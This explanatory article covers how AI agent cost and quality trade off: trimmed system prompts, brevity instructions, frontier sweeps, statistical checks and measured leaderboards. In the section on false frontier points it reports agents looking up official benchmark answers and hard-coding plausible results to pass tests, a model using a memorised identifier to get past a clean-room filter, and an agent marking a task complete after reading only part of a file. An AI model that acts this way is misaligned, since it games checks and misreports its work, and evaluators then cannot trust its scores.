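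The team replaced "always verify" with an explanation of why testing matters and a request to run the program after larger changes. Wu was not satisfied with that wording either, because it doesn't define a large change and some small changes may need testing too.

Weinberger and Hozez found that telling agents to be certain of their work led them to recheck facts they had established and rerun tests that had passed. With Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, this wording multiplied output tokens by about four (plausible range 1.4 to 8.6). Across six other models, telling the agent to compare several approaches multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4. Neither instruction detectably improved the success rate, but most of these tasks were small and the agents nearly always solved them, so extra checking could do little to raise it.

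Older models kept the full system prompt. Wu said that only the newest ones had the judgement to work without it, and that Claude Code now uses a different prompt for each model. Anthropic also removed many tool-use examples because it found that they restricted the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. Thariq Shihipar, also on the team, told Willison that early models had needed many examples, whereas newer ones were more creative than the examples they received.

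### What "no measurable loss" means

The July result shows that the newest models did not need the deleted text as a whole to do well on Anthropic's coding evaluations, but it doesn't show that each rule was harmful. Some rules may have helped and others hurt, cancelling each other out, and many may have done nothing. The evaluations may also not measure what some rules were meant to improve, since a program with far too many comments can still pass its tests. Anthropic's first tests of the word limit had also found no loss.

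The 80% figure also covers only the system prompt. In the latest release that Paixão and colleagues studied, from August 2026, the system prompt made up 13% of the first request and the tool definitions made up 77%. One tool's description was about twice as long as the whole system prompt. Anthropic says it put instructions about tools in the tools' own descriptions and moved guidance on code review and verification into files that the agent opens when needed, so some of the old guidance still exists outside the system prompt.

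OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67% in a sample of internal coding runs, though it warns that results will vary. Its recommended simplifications include removing repeated instructions, examples and unneeded tools, so the gains are weak evidence about the effect of rules in particular.

Anthropic said it made its cut partly because rules from different places conflicted. A single request could tell the agent both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments, and the model then had to work out which instruction to follow. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), an independent experiment, varied the size of the files that hold a project's instructions, the position of an instruction in them, how the files were organised, and whether they conflicted. It found that none of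 these had a detectable effect on whether a coding agent followed a given instruction. This doesn't rule out Anthropic's concern, because an agent can follow an instruction and still spend extra effort deciding to do so.

### Experiments on asking for brevity

Independent tests of brevity instructions have produced mixed results. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models and listed sensitivity to prompt wording among their weaknesses. The news site DIGIT quotes a finding from the same project that instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the tested models less reliable on facts, and in the worst case reduced their resistance to making things up by 20%. One plausible explanation is that correcting a mistaken question takes more words than answering it.

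Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a large benefit instead. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems and selected the 115 on which large models did worse than small ones. Asking for brief answers to those problems, such as under 50 words for mathematics, raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. Brevity did not narrow the gap on reading comprehension.

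The way Hakim chose the problems probably exaggerates the benefit. The models were set to give the same answer each time to the same prompt, so repeating the original prompt would mostly repeat the errors that got a problem selected. Almost any change of wording could fix some of those errors by chance. It could also undo some of the small models' lucky successes, which fits their slight decline. Testing the same brevity instruction on all 1,485 problems would show whether it helps in general.

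Both studies tested question answering rather than agents. Two others tested Caveman, a popular prompt that makes a coding agent write in clipped phrases but leaves its code and commands alone. *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks* (Cavaglione, 2026) and *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (JetBrains, 2026) each ran Claude Code on a set of tasks both with and without the prompt. The table shows Cavaglione's results with Haiku 4.5 and JetBrains' results with Sonnet 5.

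| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired tasks | 92 | 82 |
| Normal prompt | 93.5% solved | Average score 0.326 out of 1 |
| Caveman prompt | 90.2% solved | Average score 0.311 out of 1 |
| Change in output tokens | −14% | −8.5% |

Quality was slightly lower with the prompt in both tests, but neither difference is statistically significant, and JetBrains concluded that the prompt does no detectable harm. Neither test was large enough to distinguish a 3% drop from no drop, so the results are compatible with both Anthropic's finding and a harmless prompt.

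The savings were far below the 65% that Caveman's creators advertise, because most of what a coding agent writes is code and tool calls. Prose made up only 13.3% of the output in Cavaglione's normal runs. The terse agent also used more tokens than the normal one on about a third of the tasks. In the worst case, it made 69 tool calls instead of 24 and edited a second file unnecessarily. Cavaglione suspects that agents offset the savings from shorter prose by exploring more. But each version ran only once per task, so many of these increases could be due to chance.

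### What laboratories now advise

OpenAI's recent guides put less emphasis on fixed rules and more on telling the model when it has done enough. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* reserves words like "always" and "never" for requirements with no exceptions, such as safety rules. For judgement calls, such as whether to search again, it recommends telling the model how to decide.

The guide's "retrieval budget" instructs the agent to start with one broad search and to search again only for a good reason, such as a missing fact or a request for exhaustive coverage. It sets no maximum number of searches, so the agent may use one for an easy question and several for a hard one. A sample instruction for tool use calls for the "fewest useful tool loops" but adds that saving loops must not take priority over correctness.

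OpenAI offers a separate verbosity setting for answer length, with low, medium and high levels. In its GPT-5.6 guide, it warns that "Be concise" can make responses too brief, but suggests keeping such instructions where they work. A word limit alone leaves the model to decide what to keep and what to cut. OpenAI recommends telling the model what a short answer must keep, such as evidence and important caveats, and what to cut first, such as introductions and repetition.

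Developers need to review these instructions whenever the model changes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default, so developers should reconsider "be concise" instructions they wrote for earlier models. Other companies have dropped similar rules. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, found that Mistral Vibe's system prompt in April opened with a warning that users found the agent too verbose, and that a later version no longer had this opening.

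The GPT-5.6 guide suggests testing which instructions still help by starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions at a time, and rerunning the same evaluations. It counts lower resource use as an improvement only if the response still passes those evaluations.

OpenAI still uses some numerical limits. The GPT-5.5 guide's examples include an answer of under 400 words for senior business readers and a progress update of one or two sentences. These limit how much a person has to read, not how much the agent may search or check before it answers.

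## How is the frontier swept, step by step?

OpenAI's advice to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the evaluations compares a handful of versions of one prompt. A *sweep* takes this further. The evaluator runs the same tasks at many values of a setting and keeps every result, so that the best available trade-offs show up as a curve. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the tasks and the graders before seeing any results.
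2. Choose what to vary: the effort setting, the budget, the instructions, the model, the number of attempts, or several of these together.
3. Run every configuration on the same tasks, several times per task.
4. Record all the resources that each attempt uses, including attempts that fail or crash.
5. Average quality and cost over the tasks for each configuration.
6. Remove the dominated configurations.
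7. Plot the rest and show how uncertain each point is.
8. Run the finalists again on tasks that played no part in choosing them.

### Choosing the settings

Costs often span a wide range, so doubling a setting each time (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 attempts) usually covers more of that range than equal steps. Settings also interact. A cheap model at high effort may beat an expensive model at low effort, and an evaluator who varies only one setting at a time can miss that.

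The number of configurations grows quickly, however. Three models, four effort settings and two prompts make 24 configurations. With 100 tasks and three trials per task, that is 7,200 runs, or $3,600 at an average of 50 cents each. The expensive configurations account for most of that bill, because every configuration is run the same 300 times.

Caching can reduce the cost of a sweep. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) searched over combinations of methods and models for the separate steps of an agent's work. Many combinations sent identical requests to the same model, so the software stored each reply with its price and reused both. This kept the recorded cost of each configuration accurate while cutting the real cost of the sweep by up to a factor of eight. Repeated trials still need fresh calls, because a stored reply can't show how much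 a model's output varies.

### Recording every cost

An evaluator can't judge dominance without knowing what both sides cost, and published results often leave that out. *PACE* (2026) examined 474 comparisons between multi-agent systems and simpler baselines. In 353 of them, the multi-agent system was no more accurate, so the baseline would dominate it if it used fewer resources. But for 273 of these, the data didn't give each side's cost separately. *PACE* could confirm that the baseline dominated on accuracy and cost in only 51 comparisons (11%), although the true share might be as high as 74%.

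The costs of failed runs are especially easy to leave out. The *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful* mentions an agent that was still working on one programming task after five hours. The evaluators marked the task as wrong but left its time and cost out of the totals, which made the agent look cheaper than it was. They could have included the cost up to when they gave up, as a lower bound.

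### Sweeping a price

The *weighted-sum method* picks the configuration with the highest value of quality − λ × cost, the objective from the second section, for each of many values of the price λ. This takes no new runs, because changing λ only changes which existing result is best. The table applies the method to the five invented configurations from the first section at three prices, in points of quality per dollar, with the winner at each price in bold.

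| Configuration | Cost per task | Quality | λ = 60 | λ = 10 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $0.10 | 60 | **54** | 59 | 59.9 |
| Q | $0.50 | 70 | 40 | 65 | 69.5 |
| R | $0.80 | 90 | 42 | **82** | 89.2 |
| S | $1.20 | 88 | 16 | 76 | 86.8 |
| T | $2.00 | 92 | −28 | 72 | **90** |

The winner changes at two prices. R scores 30 points more than P and costs $0.70 more, which is about 42.9 points per extra dollar, so P wins when the price is above 42.9. T scores two points more than R and costs $1.20 more, which is about 1.67 points per extra dollar, so T wins when the price is below 1.67. R wins between those two prices.

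Q is not the best choice at any value of λ, even though it is on the frontier. It beats P only if λ is below 25 and beats R only if λ is above 66.7, so it can't beat both at the same λ.

### Sweeping a limit

The *ε-constraint method* uses a cost ceiling, ε (epsilon), instead of a price, and picks the best configuration that costs no more than ε. A ceiling of $0.10 selects P, $0.50 selects Q, $0.80 selects R and $2.00 selects T. The method never selects S, because any ceiling high enough for S also allows R. If the ceiling changes in small enough steps, the method finds every point on the frontier, but steps of a whole dollar would find only R and T.

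Each choice has the same form as a fixed limit. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, distinguish finding the best prompt that meets given thresholds from finding all undominated prompts. An evaluator who solves the first problem once, with a ceiling of $0.50, learns only about Q. Solving it at many ceilings also solves the second problem, so the evaluator can measure the trade-off by sweeping the limit.

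The evaluator uses this ceiling only to select among finished results, based on each configuration's average cost. A per-attempt budget changes what the agent does, so each budget value creates a new configuration. The evaluator can also sweep budgets and plot the resulting averages with those of the other configurations.

*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) varied the budget of an agent that answers questions from a network of linked data, allowing 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tool calls per question. On the larger of two question sets, a budget of 10 cut the agent off on 118 of 258 questions, and accuracy was 63.6%. A budget of 30 cut it off on only 11, and larger budgets brought no measurable gain. When the budget rarely stopped it, the agent took about 13 turns on average, but budgets below 20 still cut off many questions. An evaluator who had set a single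 limit near the average would have lost accuracy without knowing it.

### Stopping a run early or announcing the budget

The agent in that experiment knew its budget from the start and got a warning after using about 80% of it. Another way to draw a similar curve, which takes less compute, is to run the agent once for up to 50 calls and check what it had achieved after 10, 20 and 30. The resulting curve may be quite different. An agent that expects to have 50 calls may spend the first ten reading and have no result by then. With a known budget of ten, it might have read two files and answered. One long run gives a reliable curve only if the agent's early steps don't depend on how long it expects to work.

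The test should match how people will use the agent. If an operator will cut it off without warning, the evaluator should do the same. If the agent will know its budget, the evaluator should announce it, and the wording of the announcement becomes part of the configuration. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) shows the agent its used and remaining budget for each tool at every step. A prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does something similar for tokens, but counts only those the agent writes. An evaluator who used that prompt in a sweep would still have to record the input tokens, which are also billed.

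Agents don't always manage a budget well, even when they know what it is. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading agents could predict at each step how much more they would need to spend. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general ability and budget awareness.

Some agents also fail by stopping too soon. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many runs reached a limit of five million tokens, and some agents did substantially better once the experimenters removed the limit. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often finished early. In one run, it read the beginning of a file, assumed the file contained 49 items when it contained millions, answered those 49 and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A curve of quality against budget therefore measures how well the agent budgets as well as the value of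 the extra tokens.

### Mixing and the convex hull

Plot the five configurations with cost on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis. The *convex hull* of these points is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. Its upper left edge runs in straight lines from P to R and from R to T. Any price selects a corner of that edge, so no price selects Q, which lies below the line from P to R. Frontier points that some price can select are called *supported*, and Q is unsupported.

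The straight lines also show the average results of the random mixtures from the first section, in which an operator divides tasks between two agents. The mixture that sends four tasks in seven to R and the rest to P lies directly above Q, at $0.50 and about 77 points.

That helps only if the operator cares about averages. More than half of the tasks in the mixture cost $0.80 each, which would exceed a firm limit of $0.50 per task, and the rest are done only to P's standard. An operator who needs every task to reach a quality of about 70 for at most $0.50 should choose Q.

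Mixtures are also a useful baseline for more elaborate systems. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compares a team that combines two different models with a mixture of two single-model teams. If the two-model team does no better than the mixture, an operator could do as well on average by dividing the tasks between the single-model teams.

A price sweep may miss little of the frontier in practice. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) studied eight sets of configurations in which an agent's roles, such as planning and solving, could use different models. In every set, varying the price captured over 99.9% of the frontier's *hypervolume*. With two criteria, hypervolume is the area of the plot that the frontier dominates, measured from a chosen worst point.

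However, hypervolume may fall only slightly when a point that matters to some buyers is missing. In the five-configuration example, with the worst point at a cost of $2.50 and a quality of zero, removing Q reduces the area by 1.5%, from 199 to 196. But a buyer with exactly $0.50 to spend per task would have to use P instead and lose ten points of quality.

### Training an agent at each price: *AI-SearchPlanner*

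A price can also go into an agent's training, so that each price produces a different agent. Mei, Yang and Chen (2025), in *AI-SearchPlanner*, trained a small model to plan searches for a larger model that writes the answer. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward was

reward = utility + α × [(1 − turns/5) + (1 − queries/10)].

Utility depends on whether the answer is right, whether the larger model could have managed without the planning, and how sensible the search plan looks. The terms in round brackets cannot fall below zero. The coefficient α works like λ. While those terms are above zero, each extra turn lowers the reward by α/5 and each extra query lowers it by α/10.

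They trained a planner at each of five values of α and tested it on seven sets of questions. Three sets contain general questions, and the other four contain *multi-hop* questions, which require facts from several places. The table gives the average accuracy for each group.

| α | Average turns | All seven sets | Three general sets | Four multi-hop sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.26 | 59.7% | 67.1% | 54.2% |
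| 0.005 | 1.89 | 60.6% | 67.5% | 55.4% |
| 0.05 | 1.76 | 59.9% | 67.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 51.0% | 66.6% | 39.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 51.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The planner trained at α = 0.005 dominates the one trained with no penalty, since it was more accurate and took fewer turns. It may have learned to skip searches that weren't helping. But its accuracy lead is under one percentage point, and the paper reports only one result for each value of α, so random variation in training could explain it.

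The five values produced only three useful trade-offs. The two highest led to the same behaviour, a single turn of searching, and no result falls between 1 and 1.76 turns. An evaluator who wanted something in that gap would have to train at more values between 0.05 and 0.125, and might still not find it.

Training may partly explain the gap. At α = 0.125, each extra turn lowers the reward by 0.025 and each extra query lowers it by 0.0125. Accuracy is about 0.09 higher at 1.76 turns than at 1, so the planner would probably have received a higher reward by searching for longer, unless the added turns involved many queries. This kind of sweep shows the trade-offs that training found, and better ones may exist.

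The split by question type matters more to a buyer. One turn was enough for the general questions, where accuracy barely changed across the sweep, but restricting the planner to one turn lowered accuracy on the multi-hop questions by about 15 points. The overall average shows a moderate loss that neither group of users would experience, which is a good reason to draw separate curves for different kinds of task.

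### Searching for prompts: *CRAFT*

*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that are both accurate and short, using six text classification and reasoning benchmarks. Each round starts with up to four prompts. One AI editor rewrites them to improve accuracy and another shortens them, producing up to 48 new candidates in total.

Testing all of these candidates would be expensive, so CRAFT gives each one an optimistic score, equal to its average so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. It then works out what the frontier would be if those scores were right, tests the eight candidates closest to it, and keeps four that range from short to accurate. The main experiments ran for eight rounds with GPT-5.

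For comparison, they ran searches with the same editors and the same amount of testing, but ranked candidates by a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, with a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 on accuracy. The table shows two benchmarks, BeaverTails (recognising harmful content) and DisambiguationQA (working out whom a pronoun refers to). Each cell gives the best score, then the length in tokens of the shortest prompt that kept at least 95% of the starting prompt's score. The score and the length may come from different prompts in the same search.

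| Search | BeaverTails | DisambiguationQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 54.0; 607 tokens | 76.6; 512 tokens |
| Weight 0.3 on accuracy | 56.0; 239 tokens | 73.7; 190 tokens |
| Weight 0.5 on accuracy | 57.5; 296 tokens | 76.0; 251 tokens |
| Weight 0.7 on accuracy | 61.5; 419 tokens | 70.3; 228 tokens |
| CRAFT | 62.0; 613 tokens | 77.7; 225 tokens |

On DisambiguationQA, CRAFT beat the searches with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 on both measures. On BeaverTails, its best score was only half a point above that of the 0.7 search, and its shortest adequate prompt was no shorter than the starting prompt. Across all six benchmarks, CRAFT had the best average rank of seven methods, but it came first on only two. The weighted sum with equal weights came first on two others.

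The paper's theoretical argument against weighted sums is that no weight can reach frontier points like Q. The experiment mostly tests a different weakness, which is that a search with a single weight, fixed in advance, tends to explore one part of the frontier. On BeaverTails, the three weighted searches together cover a fairly wide range, from 56.0 points and 239 tokens to 61.5 points and 419 tokens. They amount to a small sweep over weights, though this took three searches where CRAFT used one.

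A fixed weight can also imply a different trade-off between accuracy and length when the candidates change. The weighted searches rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 across the current candidates. If scores range over 20 points and lengths over 1,000 tokens, equal weights make one token worth 0.02 points. If one very long candidate widens the length range to 4,000 tokens, the same weights make a token worth only 0.005 points. A weight stated in points per token would not change with the candidates.

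Cost in this study means the length of the prompt alone, excluding the input and the model's output. A short prompt would therefore count as low-cost even if it caused GPT-5 to reason for longer.

*Pareto Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) avoids weights by training a prompt writer on pairs of prompts, using only the fact that one dominates the other, so the scale of each measure doesn't matter. But when neither prompt dominates, training on the pair doesn't show how to improve, and such pairs become more common as the number of criteria grows. Sweeps have the same problem. If an evaluator counts quality, dollars, seconds, tokens and tool calls, nearly every configuration may be best at something, and the frontier then rules out very few of them.

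### Points that look undominated by luck

Suppose quality is the pass rate, and R and S have true rates of 90% and 88%. With a single trial on each of 100 tasks and independent results, S would outscore R about 29% of the time and wrongly appear on the frontier. With 1,000 tasks, this would happen about 7% of the time. Large sweeps make such errors more likely. If 20 dominated configurations each have a 10% chance of looking undominated, the plot will contain two false frontier points on average.

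Some configurations are more certain to be on the frontier than others. The cheapest one belongs there whatever its score, as long as the evaluator has measured its cost well. T is there only because it scored two points more than R, so a small random variation in the scores could remove it.

The evaluator can show this uncertainty with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and work out the frontier again. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and report how often each configuration appeared on the frontier. Each draw should take a task together with all its trials, because ten trials of one task give less information than one trial each of ten tasks.

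*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* uses the bootstrap to put a 95% interval around each accuracy. On a benchmark of financial questions, the leading team scored 60.0%, but three others, with scores from 53.3% to 57.3%, fell within its interval. The paper counts two configurations as tied if their intervals overlap. This rule is cautious because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the configurations is clear.

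Comparing configurations task by task is more precise than comparing their overall pass rates. Suppose R passes 90 of 100 tasks and S passes 88. If the results were independent, the standard error of the two-point difference would be about 4.4 points. If both ran on the same tasks and disagreed on only six, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, because tasks that both passed or both failed add almost nothing to the uncertainty. The difference would still be inconclusive, but the evaluator would need far fewer tasks to determine whether it is real.

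Evaluators take opposite approaches to configurations that may or may not be on the frontier. *Natural Language Query to Configuration for Retrieval Agents* (2026) keeps any configuration close enough to the frontier in accuracy and cost, so that an unlucky result doesn't eliminate a good one. Xie and colleagues are stricter and judge each configuration by pessimistic estimates of its quality and cost. On one benchmark, after they had spent 10% of the cost of a full evaluation, 97% of the configurations they recommended were truly on the frontier, but they had found only 58% of the frontier. The lenient rule seems better for deciding what to test further, and the strict one for deciding what to recommend.

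Evaluators can also use the results so far to choose the most useful trials to run next. Li and colleagues found that methods that do this recovered more than 90% of the true frontier's hypervolume, while simpler methods with the same budget recovered a percentage in the low to mid 80s.

In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) ranked 39 models by their strength across ten games. They scheduled fewer matches between two models once it was clear which was stronger, and so needed 61.7% fewer matches than if every pair had played the full number. For a frontier, the most valuable trials are those that could move a configuration on or off it. More trials of R and S would help settle whether S belongs on the frontier, but whether P scores 60 or 61 hardly matters.

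### Averaging tasks with very different costs

In the same set of games, poker made up 20.4% of the matches but 72.5% of the spending, so a plain average of costs would mostly reflect poker. For each game, Plomecka and colleagues instead divided each model's cost per turn by the average for all models. They then took the geometric mean of the ten ratios (the tenth root of their product), so that every game counted equally.

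The choice of average can change which agent looks cheaper. Suppose agent X costs $0.01 on an easy task and $10 on a hard one, while agent Y costs $0.02 and $9. Y has the lower plain average, at $4.51 against about $5.01. But X costs half as much as Y on the easy task and only 11% more on the hard one. If each cost is divided by the two agents' average cost on that task, X has the lower geometric mean, 0.84 against 1.12.

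Both averages are valid. The geometric mean compares agents across tasks without letting the expensive tasks dominate. The plain average predicts the bill if the test has the same mix of tasks as real use, so a company deciding what to deploy will usually need it.

### Testing the finalists on fresh tasks

Even careful averages overstate the quality of the configurations on the frontier. A configuration gets there partly because it is good and partly because the test tasks happened to suit it, and a new set of tasks removes the second advantage. If T's two-point lead over R disappeared on new tasks, for example, R would dominate T, because R costs less than half as much.

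Xie and colleagues tested their recommended configurations on new tasks for two of their workflows. These kept at least 99.93% of the hypervolume of the new frontier but included only two-thirds of the configurations on it. An operator who wants one good compromise could rely on a result like that, but someone with an unusual budget should check whether the missing third includes a better option within it.

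## What have measured frontiers and budget curves shown?

Expensive agents compared poorly with cheaper ones on one of the first cost-quality frontiers for agents. *AI Agents That Matter* ran several agents five times each on the 164 short programming problems mentioned in the first section. Each problem comes with example tests, so an agent can often detect when its code is wrong. LATS, the most expensive agent, explores a tree of alternative programs. LDB debugs a program by following its execution step by step. A retry agent called GPT-4 again, up to five times and with slightly more randomness, until the code passed the example tests.

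| Agent | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with retries | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost about 55 times as much as the retries and solved fewer problems. LDB is technically undominated because it scored 0.1 points higher, but that difference is less than one problem in 164, and the results of the five runs overlap.

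The paper also optimized an agent for both cost and accuracy by searching for prompts that were accurate and short. The test required finding every document needed to answer a question. Compared with standard prompt-optimization software, this approach cut the cost per task by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The search cost a few dollars, which the savings covered after about 1,350 tasks.

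### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues did something similar on a much larger scale in 2025. Their leaderboard covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total.

The most expensive run was on the dollar frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, less than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven benchmarks, GPT-5 and the low-effort version of o4-mini for four each, and DeepSeek R1 for none. Kapoor and colleagues used the stricter frontier that allows mixtures of agents, and they counted running no agent as an option with zero cost and zero accuracy. A very cheap model can therefore miss the frontier if its accuracy is poor, so low price alone does not explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's position.

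The frontier looked different when measured in tokens instead of dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier for only one. Its input tokens cost 12 times as much as GPT-5's, so using few tokens didn't make it cheap.

A small correction can also move a model off the frontier. In the preprint, o4-mini scored 27% on a benchmark of scientific data analysis, and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost. In the version Kapoor and colleagues published at the ICLR 2026 conference, both scored 30%, so that comparison gives no reason to pay for GPT-5. Most of the leaderboard's results come from a single run without error bars, because repeating the expensive benchmarks would have cost too much, so small corrections may change other models' positions just as easily.

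In the leaderboard's best-known result, Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning-effort settings of four models and found that the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference, chance would produce a lower score about half the time, plus some ties. The result is close to that, so it doesn't show that reasoning does harm. Small improvements would also be hard to detect. One coding benchmark, for example, had only 50 tasks, so each task was worth two percentage points. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the comparison provides little evidence about very long runs.

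The choice of agent software produced a clearer trade-off. On two benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared agents built for each benchmark with a general-purpose agent using the same models. The specialized agents were more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the general-purpose agent was usually cheaper across the leaderboard, so either kind could be on a frontier.

### How a shortcut creates a false frontier point

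A frontier plot shows only cost and score, and an agent that looks up the answers can do well on both. Suppose an agent can pass 60 of 100 tasks without looking up answers, spending $0.50 on each task. On 20 of the 40 tasks it would have failed, it finds the benchmark's answers online, spending $0.05 on each. It now passes 80 tasks at an average cost of $0.41, and it dominates a second agent that passes 75 at $0.45 without looking up answers. In real use, where nobody has posted the answers, the first agent passes 60 at $0.50, and the second agent dominates it.

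Kapoor and colleagues found behavior like this in their analysis of transcripts, part of which they checked by hand. In eight cases on a web research benchmark, agents found the official answers on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Developers can also be at fault. The software for one customer-service agent contained real test cases among its examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they dropped the results.

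Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Agents on the web research benchmark were told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had found enough evidence. On three benchmarks, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those agents might have reached the frontier if the browser had not crashed.

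Even an accurate score can fail to distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. On the web benchmarks, an agent that gives no answer and one that leaks a customer's credit card number both score zero, so if they cost the same, they appear at the same point on the plot.

### Cost and time frontiers for health questions

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to the answers matters. They asked agents to write a conclusion of up to a paragraph for each of 268 questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts summarize the research on a medical question. Language models split each conclusion into individual facts and compared them with the published review. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards accuracy and coverage.

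Agents answered the questions once with ordinary web access and once in a "clean room", where software filtered out the review and any search results published after it. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Open web: cost per question | Open web: score | Clean room: cost per question | Clean room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | $0.003 | 0.175 | $0.003 | 0.145 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | $0.014 | 0.392 | $0.013 | 0.220 |
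| o4-mini Deep Research | $0.128 | 0.427 | $0.099 | 0.315 |
| o3 Deep Research | $0.795 | 0.508 | $0.777 | 0.337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.826 | 0.382 | $0.909 | 0.297 |

Every system scored lower in the clean room, but the top four in the table stayed on the cost frontier. The bigger change for a buyer was that extra money bought less improvement. On the open web, moving from o4-mini Deep Research to o3 Deep Research raised the score by 0.081 for about 67 cents more per question. In the clean room, it raised the score by only 0.022 for about 68 cents more. An evaluator who left the published answers accessible would have overestimated the benefit of the more expensive agent almost fourfold.

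Some of the drop may come from the filter sometimes removing legitimate sources. In a check of 150 tool results, about 7% of what it removed was harmless. The filter also missed some material it should have removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a memorized identifier to fetch one review from another database, until the researchers blocked that route.

The clean-room frontier for time consisted of Sonar Reasoning Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 Deep Research, a different set from the frontier for cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost more than o3 Deep Research and scored lower, but it was faster. A doctor waiting for an answer might therefore choose it, while a team running questions overnight has no reason to. The cost frontier included o4-mini Deep Research, which was not on the time frontier.

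In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models in the clean room on 185 recent reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

### Prices and scores in November 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes a frontier that it updates as new models appear. One axis is its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The other is the weighted average cost of a task in the index, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. The table gives some results from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), with effort settings in brackets.

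| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (xhigh) | 34 | $0.12 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 33 | $0.60 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 |

Both settings of Muse Ember, Meta's low-cost model, are on the frontier. The higher setting dominates Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the same score at almost three times the cost. A price list would not have shown this gap, because the two models have the same prices for fresh input and output. Muse Ember costs less to run because it uses about a third as many output tokens and its cached input, which makes up most of the cost of the agent tasks, is 60% cheaper.

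Muse Wonder, Meta's larger model, scores eight points higher on the index than Muse Ember and costs about 50 times as much. Each extra point adds roughly 85 cents to the cost of a task. Some buyers would pay that for difficult work, but the score gap varies widely between tasks. On AutomationBench-AA, one of the index's agent tests, the two models score the same, so a buyer with similar work would gain nothing from Muse Wonder.

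Muse Ember's lead over Claude Haiku 5.5 also depends on the task. In coding, it scores higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (40.9% against 32.8%) but lower on FrontierCode 2.0 (27.2% against 34.9%). It answers fewer factual questions correctly (21.1% against 34.7%), mostly because it declines to answer 64% of them. The index alone is therefore not enough reason for a company to rule out Haiku.

The choice of tests also affects the frontier. Artificial Analysis replaced a banking test in the index with AutomationBench-AA only in September. Muse Ember's best result among the agent tests is on AutomationBench-AA, so its lead might have looked different with the earlier set of tests.

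### Raising the token budget

The frontiers so far compare different systems. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, studied how the same system's score changes as its budget grows. Their paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4).

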